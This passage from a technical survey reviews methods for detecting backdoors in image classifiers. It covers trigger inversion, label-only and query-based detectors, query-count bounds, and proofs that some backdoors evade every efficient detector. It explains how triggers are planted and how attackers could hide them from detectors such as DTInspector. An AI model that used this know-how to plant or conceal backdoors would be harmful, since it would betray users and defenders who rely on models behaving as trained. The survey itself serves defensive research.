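The noise tends to erase fragile adversarial changes, while a trigger that the model has learned thoroughly survives. The method then searches for the change p that gives the target label the highest probability in G(x + p). It caps only the L2 norm of p, the square root of the sum of its squared values, and uses no mask or penalty on the number of pixels. The change can therefore be strong in a few pixels or faint across many.

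Since every label gets the same budget, the defender can't identify the target label by the size of the change. Sun and Kolter instead check whether the change found on one picture also works on others, which requires more clean pictures. They tried SmoothInv on four backdoored models whose triggers ranged from a single pixel to a polygon of 1,126 pixels. The recovered changes succeeded 88% to 99.5% of the time, compared with 0% to 16% for Neural Cleanse given the same single picture. Only the true target label produced a change that also worked on other pictures.

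SmoothInv's search drops the assumption that the trigger is a small patch, but all the triggers it was tested on were patches, so the results give little evidence of how well it inverts warps or filters. Sun and Kolter left telling backdoored models from clean ones to future work and reported no false-alarm rate.

### Starting from the benign features

A defender has clean pictures but no triggered ones, which makes benign features easier to identify than backdoor features. Xu, Huang and colleagues built BTI-DBF on this observation. In FeatureRE's notation, it first finds a feature mask m that minimises

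ℓ(y, B(A(x) · m)) − ℓ(y, B(A(x) · (1 − m)))

where y is now the true label of x. The features that m keeps should be enough to classify clean pictures correctly, and the leftover features should give wrong answers. BTI-DBF then trains a network G to alter pictures by minimising

‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) · m‖ − ‖(A(x) − A(G(x))) · (1 − m)‖

with a cap on the difference between x and G(x). In other words, G has to disturb the leftover features as much as possible while keeping the benign ones still.

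Neither formula contains a target label, so the defender can run one search instead of a separate search for every label. The defender then feeds the altered pictures to the model and sees which label it predicts most often. The search took 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, and UNICORN took more than 20 times as long.

Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each of six attacks and ran every method five times on each model. BTI-DBF found the right target in every run for five attacks and in 98% of runs for the sixth. On models with warping triggers, FeatureRE found it in 18% of runs and UNICORN in 86%. The test included no clean models, so these figures measure only how well each method identifies the target of a model already known to be backdoored, not how often it raises false alarms.

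*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the first formula also has a flaw, which is that it lets the mask keep nearly everything. The formula rewards a mask when the classifier does well on the features it keeps and badly on the remainder, and the classifier does badly on a remainder that is almost empty. On a model with a patch trigger, the mask's values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, leaving almost nothing in which to look for a backdoor. In *BAN*'s tests, BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 models with patch triggers, 7 of 20 with warping triggers and none of 20 with blended triggers. Adding a penalty on the size of the mask raised these counts to 18, 18 and 20. *REFINE* (2025) also reports that BTI-DBF produced something quite different from a blended trigger, though it recovered a patch well.

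Their own detector, BAN, adds noise to the model's neurons and leaves the picture unchanged. It multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are small numbers chosen to make the model do worst on clean pictures. The resulting errors spread over many labels in a clean model but concentrate on the target label in a backdoored one, because the noise activates the shortcut that the trigger would normally activate. BAN then uses the repaired mask to run the noisy model on the leftover features alone, which strengthens the effect. It flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label.

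This method limits the size of the noise, so it doesn't matter whether the trigger is a patch, a filter or a warp. However, it doesn't give the defender a picture of the trigger.

### Strong triggers in clean models

FeatureRE and UNICORN flag a model as backdoored when a recovered trigger's success rate passes a fixed threshold. Allowing the search more kinds of change can't lower the best success rate available to it, even on a clean model. If the search does find the best change, loosening a limit can therefore add alarms but never remove one. Wang, Mei and colleagues saw this when they varied how far FeatureRE could alter an image. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.35 reduced the number of backdoored models it missed from 2 of 20 to none, but increased the number of clean models it flagged from none to 3 of 20.

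The accidental shortcuts in clean models can be strong. Tao took an ordinary ImageNet classifier with no planted backdoor and looked for a pattern that would make it classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. Changing 822 of about 50,000 pixels worked on 70% of new turtle pictures. Neural Cleanse had missed this weakness, finding only a pattern that changed about 27,000 pixels and worked 28% of the time. Tao calls such patterns natural backdoors and suggests how they arise. If one person in a face dataset always wears the same unusual glasses, a model may learn to identify that person by the glasses.

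Comparing labels with one another, as the anomaly index does, gives some protection because a better search shrinks the patches for all labels. The comparison fails when one clean label is much easier to reach than the rest.

Xu, Liu and colleagues reran the main methods on CIFAR-10 models with three architectures. The table adds up their counts, so each cell is the number of models flagged out of 60. The colour-depth attack, which uses fewer shades of each colour as its trigger, comes from another paper by members of the UNICORN team.

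| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| Colour depth | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

FeatureRE and UNICORN catch many backdoored models that Neural Cleanse misses. But FeatureRE also flags a sixth of clean models and UNICORN flags a third, compared with about one in 20 in their own papers. At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 downloaded models were backdoored, UNICORN would catch about 8 of them and also flag 330 clean models.

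The newer inverters did worse than Neural Cleanse on plain patches. Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each backdoor showed up among the features and found that patches showed up much more weakly than warps or input-aware triggers. A search tuned to prominent backdoor features can therefore miss patches, so a defender with enough time has reason to run a patch search as well.

BAN has the best results in the table, catching 290 of 300 backdoored models with no false alarms. But its inventors ran the comparison, and with only 60 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. They also tried an attack designed to hide in feature space, which uses input-aware triggers that work only on certain classes. BAN and the repaired BTI-DBF flagged all 20 such models, while Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN flagged none. UNICORN's result is hard to explain,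 since it had flagged 6 of 20 clean models with the same architecture.

Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a TrojAI tool meant to reduce false alarms by testing whether a trigger recovered by another method is natural. Roughly, it checks whether the trigger relies on the same features that ordinarily separate the two classes. For example, a pattern that makes the model classify turtles as kangaroos by adding kangaroo-like features is probably natural.

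*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) builds a similar idea into the search and explains it with a linear classifier, which scores a class by multiplying the input z by a weight vector w. For a clean class, training can make w a weighted sum of that class's own examples. For the target class, w also contains a term αb, where b is a poisoned sample. A detector that looks for the unit-length z with the highest score may find high values for both, especially if the clean class has distinctive features. If z must be perpendicular to every clean example of the class, a clean class's score drops to exactly zero, because its w is a weighted sum of those examples. The target class keeps a positive score, equal to the length of the part of αb that is perpendicular to the clean examples.

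Deep networks don't follow this algebra exactly, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead. They use a small clean dataset to learn which features are typical of each class, then penalise the search when its altered images produce those features. The penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse and other detectors with few changes, and it improved several of them. It is also meant to expose backdoors planted with very little poisoned data, which can otherwise leave too weak a signal for the target label to stand out.

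### Results on newer benchmarks

Two benchmarks are much larger than the comparisons above. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models across 12 architectures, and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) compares older detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. Both include Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE but not UNICORN, BTI-DBF or BAN. Most of the competing detectors in these benchmarks need no clean pictures.

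The second benchmark sets the older detectors' alarm thresholds using 65 clean and 970 backdoored models that are separate from the test. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but a defender who has downloaded one suspicious model has no such collection to calibrate on.

Contest results give some idea of how well detectors work on models their builders didn't choose. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes the Rayan AI Contest, in which teams had to classify image models as backdoored or clean. The models came from a private set that mixed several datasets and attacks. The winning team was right 79% of the time, the runner-up 78% and the tenth-placed team 65%. The organisers allowed one minute of computing per model on a single graphics card. At the speeds reported for CIFAR-10, BAN would just fit within that limit, while UNICORN would take far longer.

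Thresholds can also fail when clean models come from an unfamiliar training process. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector for language models that wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes before comparing them removed both errors. The image results above have the same weakness, since the repaired BTI-DBF flagged none of 20 clean models with one architecture and 6 of 20 with another.

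## Judging a whole model through queries alone

Neural Cleanse and the later inverters calculate gradients using the model's weights. Someone who rents a model through an online interface can only send it images and read its outputs. With enough queries, they can estimate a gradient or search for a trigger without using gradients.

### Estimating a gradient from the answers

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the model gives the target label a probability of 0.20. Near this picture, the probability rises by 0.4 per unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 0.2 per unit in the second. The gradient is therefore (0.4, −0.2), but the defender doesn't know that. They shift each pixel up or down by 0.1 and query the model four times:

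| Direction of shift | Probability of the target label |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.22 |
| (1, −1) | 0.26 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.14 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.18 |

They then multiply each direction by its probability, average the results and divide by the size of the shift:

first pixel: (0.22 + 0.26 − 0.14 − 0.18) / (4 × 0.1) = 0.4

second pixel: (0.22 − 0.26 + 0.14 − 0.18) / (4 × 0.1) = −0.2

This recovers the gradient exactly because the four shifts balance. A real picture has too many pixels to try every combination, so the defender draws shifts at random, and random shifts rarely balance. If the four draws were (1, 1) twice, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the same calculation would give (1.4, 0.8), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. If the defender first subtracts the average probability, 0.21, from each answer, the result is (0.35, −0.25), which is much closer to the true gradient. More draws reduce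 the remaining error.

With labels alone, the method can work only at the boundary between two classes. The defender records +1 if the model returns the target label and −1 if it doesn't. Far from the boundary, all four shifts give −1, so the estimate is zero. If the picture lies exactly on the boundary, the first two shifts give +1 and the other two give −1. The estimate then correctly points towards brightening the first pixel but shows no effect for the second. Using shifts in many other directions would correct this.

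### Searching for a patch with scores

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, adapted Neural Cleanse to use estimated gradients. Their detector, B3D, keeps Neural Cleanse's loss, size penalty and comparison of patch sizes across labels. It needs the model's probability for every class.

B3D doesn't adjust the mask directly. It gives each pixel a probability q of belonging to the patch, draws 50 random masks from these probabilities, and measures the loss F for each one. The estimated gradient for a pixel is the average of

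F(m) · 2(m − q)

where m is 1 if the mask includes the pixel and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose q is 0.5 for some pixel, and the loss averages 2.0 for masks that include it and 2.6 for masks that leave it out. If half of the masks include the pixel, the estimate is (2.0 − 2.6) / 2 = −0.3. Since raising q would lower the loss, B3D raises q. Another 50 draws give the gradient for the patch's colours, by the method in the two-pixel example.

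Dong and colleagues tested 429 backdoored and 143 clean models on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ten classes of ImageNet. B3D missed 11 of the backdoored models and flagged 2 of the clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which had access to the models' weights, missed 8 and flagged 10. Dong and colleagues attribute its extra false alarms to masks with values between 0 and 1, which let it find large, faint patches that count as small. B3D's random masks contain only 0s and 1s, so it tends to find solid patches.

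Both detectors also used a second rule, which flags a label if its patch is smaller than a quarter of the median patch size. Unlike the anomaly index, this rule can work with only two labels. For example, patch sizes of 5 and 75 have a median of 40, so the smaller patch falls below the cutoff of 10.

B3D often flagged other labels along with the true target, as it did in 33 of the 43 traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger. The triggers in the main tests were also an easy case for a patch search, covering at most 3 by 3 pixels on the small images and 15 by 15 on ImageNet's much larger ones.

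The main version of B3D used 10,000 clean test pictures for CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet. A second version uses synthetic pictures instead, and it matched the first on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and scored 95.5% instead of 96% on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, whose pictures are small, the second version starts from random noise and uses queries to adjust each picture until the model assigns it a chosen label. The synthetic pictures have to cover all the labels evenly, because if the model already gave most of them the same label, the search would find a tiny patch for that label even in a clean model.

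DeepInspect, a 2019 detector by Huili Chen and colleagues, is the "black-box" method that Guo and colleagues criticized for needing the model's weights. According to Dong and colleagues, "black-box" in DeepInspect means that the defender has no clean dataset. The method still needs gradients, so a defender who can only send queries cannot use it.

### Working from labels alone

AEVA, the label-only detector by Guo and colleagues, takes a single clean picture and looks for a small change that gives it the label under test, so it doesn't need to find one patch that works on every picture. The result is an ordinary adversarial example. The defender can bring the picture to the class boundary by mixing it with a clean picture that already has that label. Halving the interval ten times locates the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. AEVA then estimates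 the gradient from 200 slightly shifted copies.

In a backdoored model, the resulting change tends to concentrate on a few pixels in the trigger area. Guo and colleagues prove that this happens in a linear model and a simple kernel model as the number of poisoned samples grows without limit. For deep networks, they rely on experiments. AEVA scales the values in the change to add up to 1, then uses the largest value to measure the concentration.

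One picture is not enough to identify a target label. In a test on CIFAR-10, 47% of the peaks for a target label fell within the range for clean labels. The chance that the peaks from six independent pictures would all fall within that range is 0.47⁶, or about 1%. For each label, AEVA therefore takes the highest peak among the pictures of each class, adds up these peaks, and calculates an anomaly index. It flags an index above 4, a threshold that Guo and colleagues chose using a separate set of backdoored and clean models.

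AEVA was tested on 240 backdoored and 240 clean models for each of three datasets. A backdoored model counted as detected only if AEVA flagged the target label and no other.

| Dataset | Labels | Backdoored models detected | Clean models passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 96.7% | 99.2% |

A larger trigger spreads the change over more pixels and lowers the peak. On Tiny ImageNet, AEVA stopped identifying the target label once the trigger reached about 14 by 14 pixels, or 5% of the image. When three triggers shared the same target label, the detection rate fell to 48.3%, but summing the five largest values instead of using only the largest raised it to 88.3%.

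AEVA isn't designed for faint triggers that cover the whole picture, but Guo and colleagues suggest another way to detect them. They argue that because such a trigger changes the label by altering each pixel only slightly, every clean picture must lie close to the decision boundary. When they added faint random noise to clean pictures, models with this kind of trigger misclassified 67.8% of them, compared with 0.2% for clean models. The check needs very few queries, but they tried it on only one network design and one dataset, and some clean models may also be sensitive to noise.

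In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) map a model's labels on a plane through three clean pictures, such as a frog, a ship and a dog. Every point on the plane is a mixture of the three. They query the model at each point of a square grid on the plane and colour the point by its label. The three original labels cover large areas of a clean model's map, but in a backdoored model those areas shrink and the target label takes over much of the surrounding space.

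Model X-ray has two ways of measuring this. One is the share of the map that still has the labels of the three pictures. The other is the Rényi entropy of the areas,

(1 / (1 − α)) · log(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α)

where pᵢ is the share of the map with label i and α is 10. Suppose that five labels cover 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of one map. The entropy is about 1.32, using natural logarithms. If one label covers 80% of another map and several share the rest, the entropy is about 0.25. With α this high, the result depends almost entirely on the largest area, whose label is also the best guess at the target if there is only one.

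Su and colleagues tested Model X-ray against seven attacks on four combinations of dataset and network, and report that it did better than existing detectors. The defender needs a few clean pictures from every class. The defender also needs to know what a normal map looks like, because a single entropy value for the whole model can't be compared across labels the way patch sizes can.

The map extends beyond the three pictures by a factor of five, which may cause a further problem when the model is rented. If a pixel has brightness 100 in one picture and 200 in another, going five times the distance from the first to the second gives 600, but ordinary image files only allow values up to 255. An interface that accepts only such files would have to clip or reject those points.

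### Searching without a gradient

A defender can also generate candidate triggers, test them and improve the best ones. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) does this with importance splitting, a technique for estimating the chance of very rare events.

Suppose that one random patch in a million activates the backdoor. Random guessing would take about a million attempts to find one. Importance splitting could start with 100 random patches, keep the 50 that come closest to working, replace the rest with slightly altered copies of them, and repeat. If each round halves the odds, 20 rounds reach one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, after testing only about 1,100 patches (the first 100, then 50 new ones in each round). This idealised case assumes that patches can improve in small steps. REStore can use raw scores, probabilities or labels alone, and it also uses the recovered trigger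 to clean incoming pictures. Le Roux and colleagues tested it on digits, CIFAR-10 and faces.

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a trigger using class probabilities and only 32 clean pictures. The defender first chooses a trigger template, such as a patch, a blended pattern or a warp. DeBackdoor then looks for the settings, such as a patch's position, shape and colours, that give the highest attack success rate.

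The success rate itself makes a poor guide because small improvements don't affect it. Suppose a candidate trigger gives the target label a probability of 0.10 and another label 0.80. A slightly better candidate changes these to 0.30 and 0.60. The picture still gets the wrong label from the attacker's point of view, so the success rate stays at zero. DeBackdoor therefore replaces each yes or no with

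1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

where δ is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. With λ set to 10, the score for this picture rises from 0.001 to 0.047, so the search can tell that the second candidate is better. The average over all the pictures approximates the success rate.

(The recommended setting in the paper, λ = 0.6, can't be on the scale of this formula. Since δ is never above 1, the score could then never exceed 0.65, but Popovic and colleagues report scores up to 99.9%.)

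The search uses simulated annealing, which makes a small random change to the trigger at each step and keeps the change if the score goes up. It also keeps some changes that lower the score, many at first and fewer later, so that it doesn't get stuck on a trigger that no small change improves. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing finds the best solution given enough steps, but the proofs don't guarantee success within the 10,000 steps used for each label.

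On 2,000 models from a public contest, DeBackdoor separated backdoored from clean models perfectly (an AUROC of 1) for blended triggers. It did the same for patch triggers on three of the four datasets, but its AUROC fell to 0.9 on the fourth, which contains handwritten digits. Some of the contest's patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. A patch that large can turn one digit into another, so the search also found strong triggers in clean models. Whenever DeBackdoor got the target label wrong, its answer was 8, which is easy to make by adding strokes to other digits.

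DeBackdoor also reached an AUROC of 1 on the warping attack by Nguyen and Tran. Popovic and colleagues found that AEVA did little better than guessing on these models, and that B3D did so only on handwritten digits. AEVA and B3D look for a small patch, while DeBackdoor used a template with the same kind of warp as the attack.

Because DeBackdoor relies on templates, a defender should expect worse results than these against an unknown attack. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which can miss an attack that isn't on its list. However, they found that a model with picture-specific triggers can also respond to a simpler fixed trigger, as Tao had found with warps. A template for the simpler trigger can then be enough to detect the backdoor.

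Detection also depends on the threshold, which is usually a score of 95%. For one attack that uses faint noise tailored to each picture, the best triggers DeBackdoor found in backdoored CIFAR-10 models scored 75% on average. On traffic signs, when every class had its own target, the average was 59%. Clean models scored 10% to 16%, so the AUROC was still 1, but a defender using the 95% threshold would have judged many of the backdoored models clean.

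In a separate comparison, DeBackdoor caught between 74% and 100% of backdoored models across 24 combinations of dataset and attack, with a false alarm rate of at most 4%. Neural Cleanse caught no more than 33% of models whose triggers work only on pictures of one class, though most of the figures for competing detectors came from an earlier paper. Popovic and colleagues say that having the weights is still an advantage, and attribute the white-box detectors' lower scores to those detectors' narrower assumptions.

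A high-scoring trigger doesn't prove bad intent. Some developers plant a trigger as a watermark so they can later show a model is theirs. DeBackdoor would flag such a model, and the defender would have to find out what the trigger was for.

### The cost in queries

On the defender's own computer, DeBackdoor takes about a minute per label to search for a patch in a CIFAR-10 model. Through an online interface, the main constraint is the number of queries. The table gives rough figures for a ten-label model, calculated from the published settings. B3D's total depends on the number of search steps and the number of pictures used at each step, and Dong and colleagues report neither a fixed number of steps nor a total.

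| Detector | Output needed | Clean pictures for CIFAR-10 | Queries for ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | 10,000, or 1,000 synthetic | 1,000 candidate patches per step, each tested on a batch of pictures |
| AEVA | Labels | 400 | At least 720,000 |
| DeBackdoor | Probabilities | 32 | About 3.2 million |

For each of the ten labels, AEVA runs one search from each of 40 pictures in each of the nine other classes, which makes 3,600 searches. Each gradient estimate takes 200 queries, so one step of every search takes 720,000 queries, and a real search takes more than one step. DeBackdoor uses 10,000 steps with 32 pictures, or 320,000 queries per label, though Popovic and colleagues found that a tenth as many steps were enough for warps.

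DeBackdoor's 3.2 million queries would take nearly four days at ten queries a second. The number of queries AEVA needs grows roughly with the square of the number of labels. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 labels, one step of every search would take 318 million queries, or about a year at the same speed. Guo and colleagues found that pictures from only eight classes were enough to detect most of the backdoors, which would cut this to about 13 million queries, or 15 days.

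The number of queries Model X-ray needs doesn't depend directly on the number of labels. One map with a grid of 100 by 100 points takes 10,000 queries, so 20 maps would take 200,000.

### How few queries could be enough

These counts are for particular methods, and a better method might need fewer. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) study the fewest queries with which any method could succeed. The defender's task, which they call functional recovery, is to find a trigger whose attack success rate reaches a chosen threshold, whether or not it is the attacker's own. The defender sees only labels but has unlimited computing power, so only the number of queries matters.

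They first bound the cost of trying random candidates. If a share ρ of all candidates works, testing

(1 / ρ) · ln(2 / δ)

of them is enough, with a total chance of failure of at most δ. For one working candidate in a million and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 3.7 million candidates. Each one has to be tested on enough pictures to measure its success rate. If every candidate's true rate is at least 10 percentage points away from the threshold, their formula gives 976 pictures per candidate, or about 3.6 billion queries in total.

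A defender who chooses each query based on earlier answers can do far better, but how much better varies. In the main theorem, the defender knows the target label, has a list of candidate triggers, and knows that the model is one of H possible models. Hwang and Seok construct two such families of models, called FAST and SLOW. Each model has exactly one working trigger, and corresponding models in the two families have the same one, so every candidate has the same attack success rate in both families.

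The families also have identical response marginals. A response marginal is the share of models in the family that return each label to a given query. Yet the smallest numbers of queries that always suffice are

FAST: log₂(2H / 3)

SLOW: H / 3 − 1

where H is 3 · 2ⁿ⁻¹ for a whole number n of at least 3. With 24 possible models, the defender needs 4 queries for FAST and 7 for SLOW. With 1,572,864 models, the numbers are 20 and 524,287.

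In the 24-model case, the difference comes from sixteen models, because the other eight give the same answers in both families. In FAST, a useful query returns label 1 for eight of the sixteen and label 2 for the other eight. Each further useful query halves the models that remain, so four answers narrow the sixteen down to one.

The corresponding queries in SLOW also split the sixteen models evenly between the two labels. But within one group of eight models, each query separates only one model from the other seven. If the true model is in that group, the defender may rule out only one model per query and need seven queries. The response marginals give only the number of models that return each label, not which ones.

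If the defender learns only whether the answer was the target label, FAST loses its advantage, and both families need H − 1 queries, or 23 for 24 models. This matters for detector design because AEVA's gradient estimate discards the same information by recording every label other than the target as −1.

Hwang and Seok also trained image classifiers that behave like the two families, with 12, 24 and 48 possible models, and confirmed the predicted numbers of queries. The gap between the families keeps growing even if the defender accepts some fixed chance of failure. A real defender doesn't have a complete list of possible models, so they can't use the theorem to calculate how many queries they need. The theorem does show that they can't predict that number from how well the triggers work.

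### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that an attacker who controls a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect through queries. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which also limits how many queries it can make. The attacker can activate the backdoor by slightly changing any input.

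The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding an input that activates the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature, so more queries or a cleverer search wouldn't help. If researchers broke one signature scheme, backdoors that relied on it would lose their protection, but the theorem would still hold as long as some other scheme was secure.

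The query result doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for that case, but only for networks with a single layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to standard pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard to solve.

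What a defender can protect depends on what the attacker can build. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) examines which classes of functions a defender can protect. Efficient defenders can protect every class that an algorithm can learn efficiently and some others, but not all classes.

The 2022 theorem shows that some backdoors can escape every efficient query-based detector, so no such detector can certify that an arbitrary model is clean. But it doesn't rule out detecting ordinary poisoned models. An attacker who can only poison the training data has much less control over what the model learns. When Dong and colleagues moved a one-pixel trigger around the picture, it worked in many positions besides the original one. A search can therefore find a working trigger without finding the exact original, whereas an almost valid signature would not activate the theorem's backdoor.

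## DTInspector: using the model's confidence on its training data

Someone who can only poison a dataset depends on ordinary training to plant the backdoor. DTInspector looks for a side effect of that training, which is that the model tends to be unusually confident about its poisoned samples. Wang and colleagues call it a defence against "black-box" attacks, but the term describes only the attacker. The defender needs both the model's weights and its training data, though no extra clean pictures. (This is the team behind the frequency attack, not the one behind Neural Cleanse.)

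The method suits a company that has trained a model on pictures from the web, where an attacker may have planted poisoned ones. It doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model without its training data.

### Higher confidence on poisoned samples

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. Wang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with a small square trigger at increasing rates. At each rate, they compared the model's confidence on the poisoned and the clean training pictures that carried the target label. When the ASR reached 85%, the average confidence was 0.95 on poisoned pictures and 0.92 on clean ones. They then raised the poisoning rate of six attacks in steps of 0.1 percentage points until each attack's ASR passed 95%. For all six, the model was clearly more confident about most of the poisoned pictures than about the clean ones.

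A likely reason is that poisoned samples are easy to learn, since they share a trigger and a label. An attacker who uses only a few poisoned samples needs the model to learn the link between the two firmly, or the trigger won't work on new pictures.

Wang and colleagues also give a theorem that limits how much higher the backdoored model's loss on clean data can be than that of a model trained without poison. With high probability, this extra loss is at most the sum of three terms. One grows with the flexibility of the type of model, and another shrinks as the training set grows. The third is based on the absolute difference, for each poisoned picture, between the clean model's loss for the true label and the backdoored model's loss for the target label. It is twice the sum of these differences, weighted by the poisoning rate in each class.

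Wang and colleagues conclude that a high ASR is unlikely if there are few poisoned samples and poisoning barely changes the confidence. The theorem gives little support for this conclusion. It only gives an upper bound, so although a small last term limits the extra loss, a large one doesn't show that the extra loss is large. The bound also doesn't depend on the sign of each difference, so it can't show that confidence goes up rather than down.

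Extra loss on clean data also doesn't measure an attack's success. In one of the paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor had an ASR of 96.34% but lowered clean accuracy only from 85.85% to 85.05%. The theorem connects clean loss to attack success by ignoring the trigger's effect on the picture. If a stamped picture counts as identical to the original, a model that gives the stamped one the target label must get the original wrong, but a real backdoored model treats the two pictures differently.

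Neglecting the trigger also leaves a gap in the proof given in *Confidence Matters* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper. The last step in effect replaces the backdoored model's loss for a poisoned picture's true label with the clean model's loss for that label, and the two can differ greatly. If the backdoored model gives the true label a probability of 0.01, its loss is about 4.6, while a clean model that gives it 0.92 has a loss of about 0.08.

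Finally, the theorem covers only models trained in the ordinary way on poisoned data. An attacker who controls training could add a penalty that keeps the model's confidence on poisoned samples normal. The support for the observation therefore comes from the experiments.

### Breaking the trigger with a patch

A difference of 0.03 in average confidence is too small to identify a backdoor reliably, so DTInspector uses confidence only to choose which pictures to examine. For each label, it takes three steps:

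1. Among the training pictures with that label, select the 50 with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest.
2. Search for a small patch that makes the model give the 50 most confident pictures any other label.
3. Stamp the patch on the 50 least confident pictures and record the transfer ratio, the share of them whose predicted label changes.

The patch has the same mask m and pattern Δ as in Neural Cleanse. The search maximises the sum of

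(1 − p(x′))²

over the 50 most confident pictures, minus λ · |m|. Here p(x′) is the probability of the label under test once the picture carries the patch. The search adjusts λ to keep the patch small while still changing the label of at least 95% of these pictures.

DTInspector looks for a patch that stops the model from assigning pictures to a label, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one that causes it to assign them to that label. Suppose an attacker has stamped white squares on various traffic signs and labelled them all as stop signs. The 50 pictures that the model most confidently classifies as stop signs will then mostly be other signs with a white square in the corner. Covering or disrupting the square is enough to make the model classify a yield sign as a yield sign again. The 50 pictures that it least confidently classifies as stop signs are mostly real stop signs without a square,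 so a patch in that corner has little effect on them and the transfer ratio is low.

The pictures labelled as yield signs contain no trigger for the patch to disrupt. To change the prediction for nearly all the pictures the model classifies confidently, the patch has to outweigh the shape and colours that identify a yield sign, which makes it a universal adversarial perturbation. Such a patch should also work on the pictures classified with the least confidence, because their predictions are easier to change, so the transfer ratio is high.

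This explanation fits less well when the attacker poisons only pictures that already belong to the target class, as in the reflection attack. Removing a reflection from a stop sign still leaves a stop sign, so breaking the trigger might not change the label.

Suppose a model with ten labels has these transfer ratios, in per cent:

30, 90, 92, 94, 94, 96, 96, 98, 98, 100

The median is 95 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 3. The anomaly index of the lowest label is

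(95 − 30) / (1.4826 × 3) = 65 / 4.45 ≈ 14.6

DTInspector flags a label if its transfer ratio is unusually low and its index is above 3.5, so it flags this one. The label with the next lowest transfer ratio has an index of 1.1.

If all the ratios are above 90%, DTInspector classifies the model as clean regardless of the index. Without this exception, a model with nine labels at 100% and one at 96% would have a MAD of zero, and the harmless difference of 4 points would make the index infinite.

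A very high index doesn't necessarily mean a stronger backdoor. With 50 pictures per label, the transfer ratio moves in steps of 2 percentage points. For ten labels, the smallest nonzero MAD is therefore 1 point, so the index can't exceed 100 / 1.4826, or about 67. Wang and colleagues report values as high as 199.65 on CIFAR-10, so their calculation must include another step, perhaps a substitute for a MAD of zero.

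### Detection results

Wang and colleagues tested 21 combinations of six attacks and four datasets, which had between 10 and 16 labels. The triggers included patches, faint waves, reflections and changes in the frequency domain. DTInspector distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one and identified the target label in 20 of the 21.

The exception was the reflection attack Refool on the PubFig face dataset. The reflection covers the middle of the face, so a patch that breaks it also hides the features the model uses to recognise anyone. The patch changed the labels of the least confident pictures too, and the target label didn't stand out, with an index of only 1.07.

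DTInspector detected some attacks only narrowly. In the earlier version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report indices of 3.66, 3.7, 4.5 and 4.9 for four attacks on traffic signs, against a threshold of 3.5. For the reflection attack on traffic signs, they list 4.9 in one table and 6.34 in another. If repeated runs can differ this much, the attack with an index of 3.66 could easily have escaped detection.

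The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. Clean models had indices from 0.98 to 2.47, but each dataset has the same value for every attack, which suggests that there was only one clean model per dataset. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean models would still flag none of four clean models one time in 16.

When Wang and colleagues enlarged the square trigger on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger of 13 by 13 pixels or more, while DTInspector still detected one of 22 by 22 pixels, which covers nearly half of the image. A large trigger can still be easy to break, because DTInspector's patch only has to disrupt the trigger's most important pixels.

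They also tried three variations on the patch attack, all on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | DTInspector | DTInspector's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger works on pictures of one class | Detected | Detected | 16.19 |
| Three triggers, one target label | Detected | Detected | 36.74 |
| Three triggers, each with its own target label | Missed | Detected | 62.72 |

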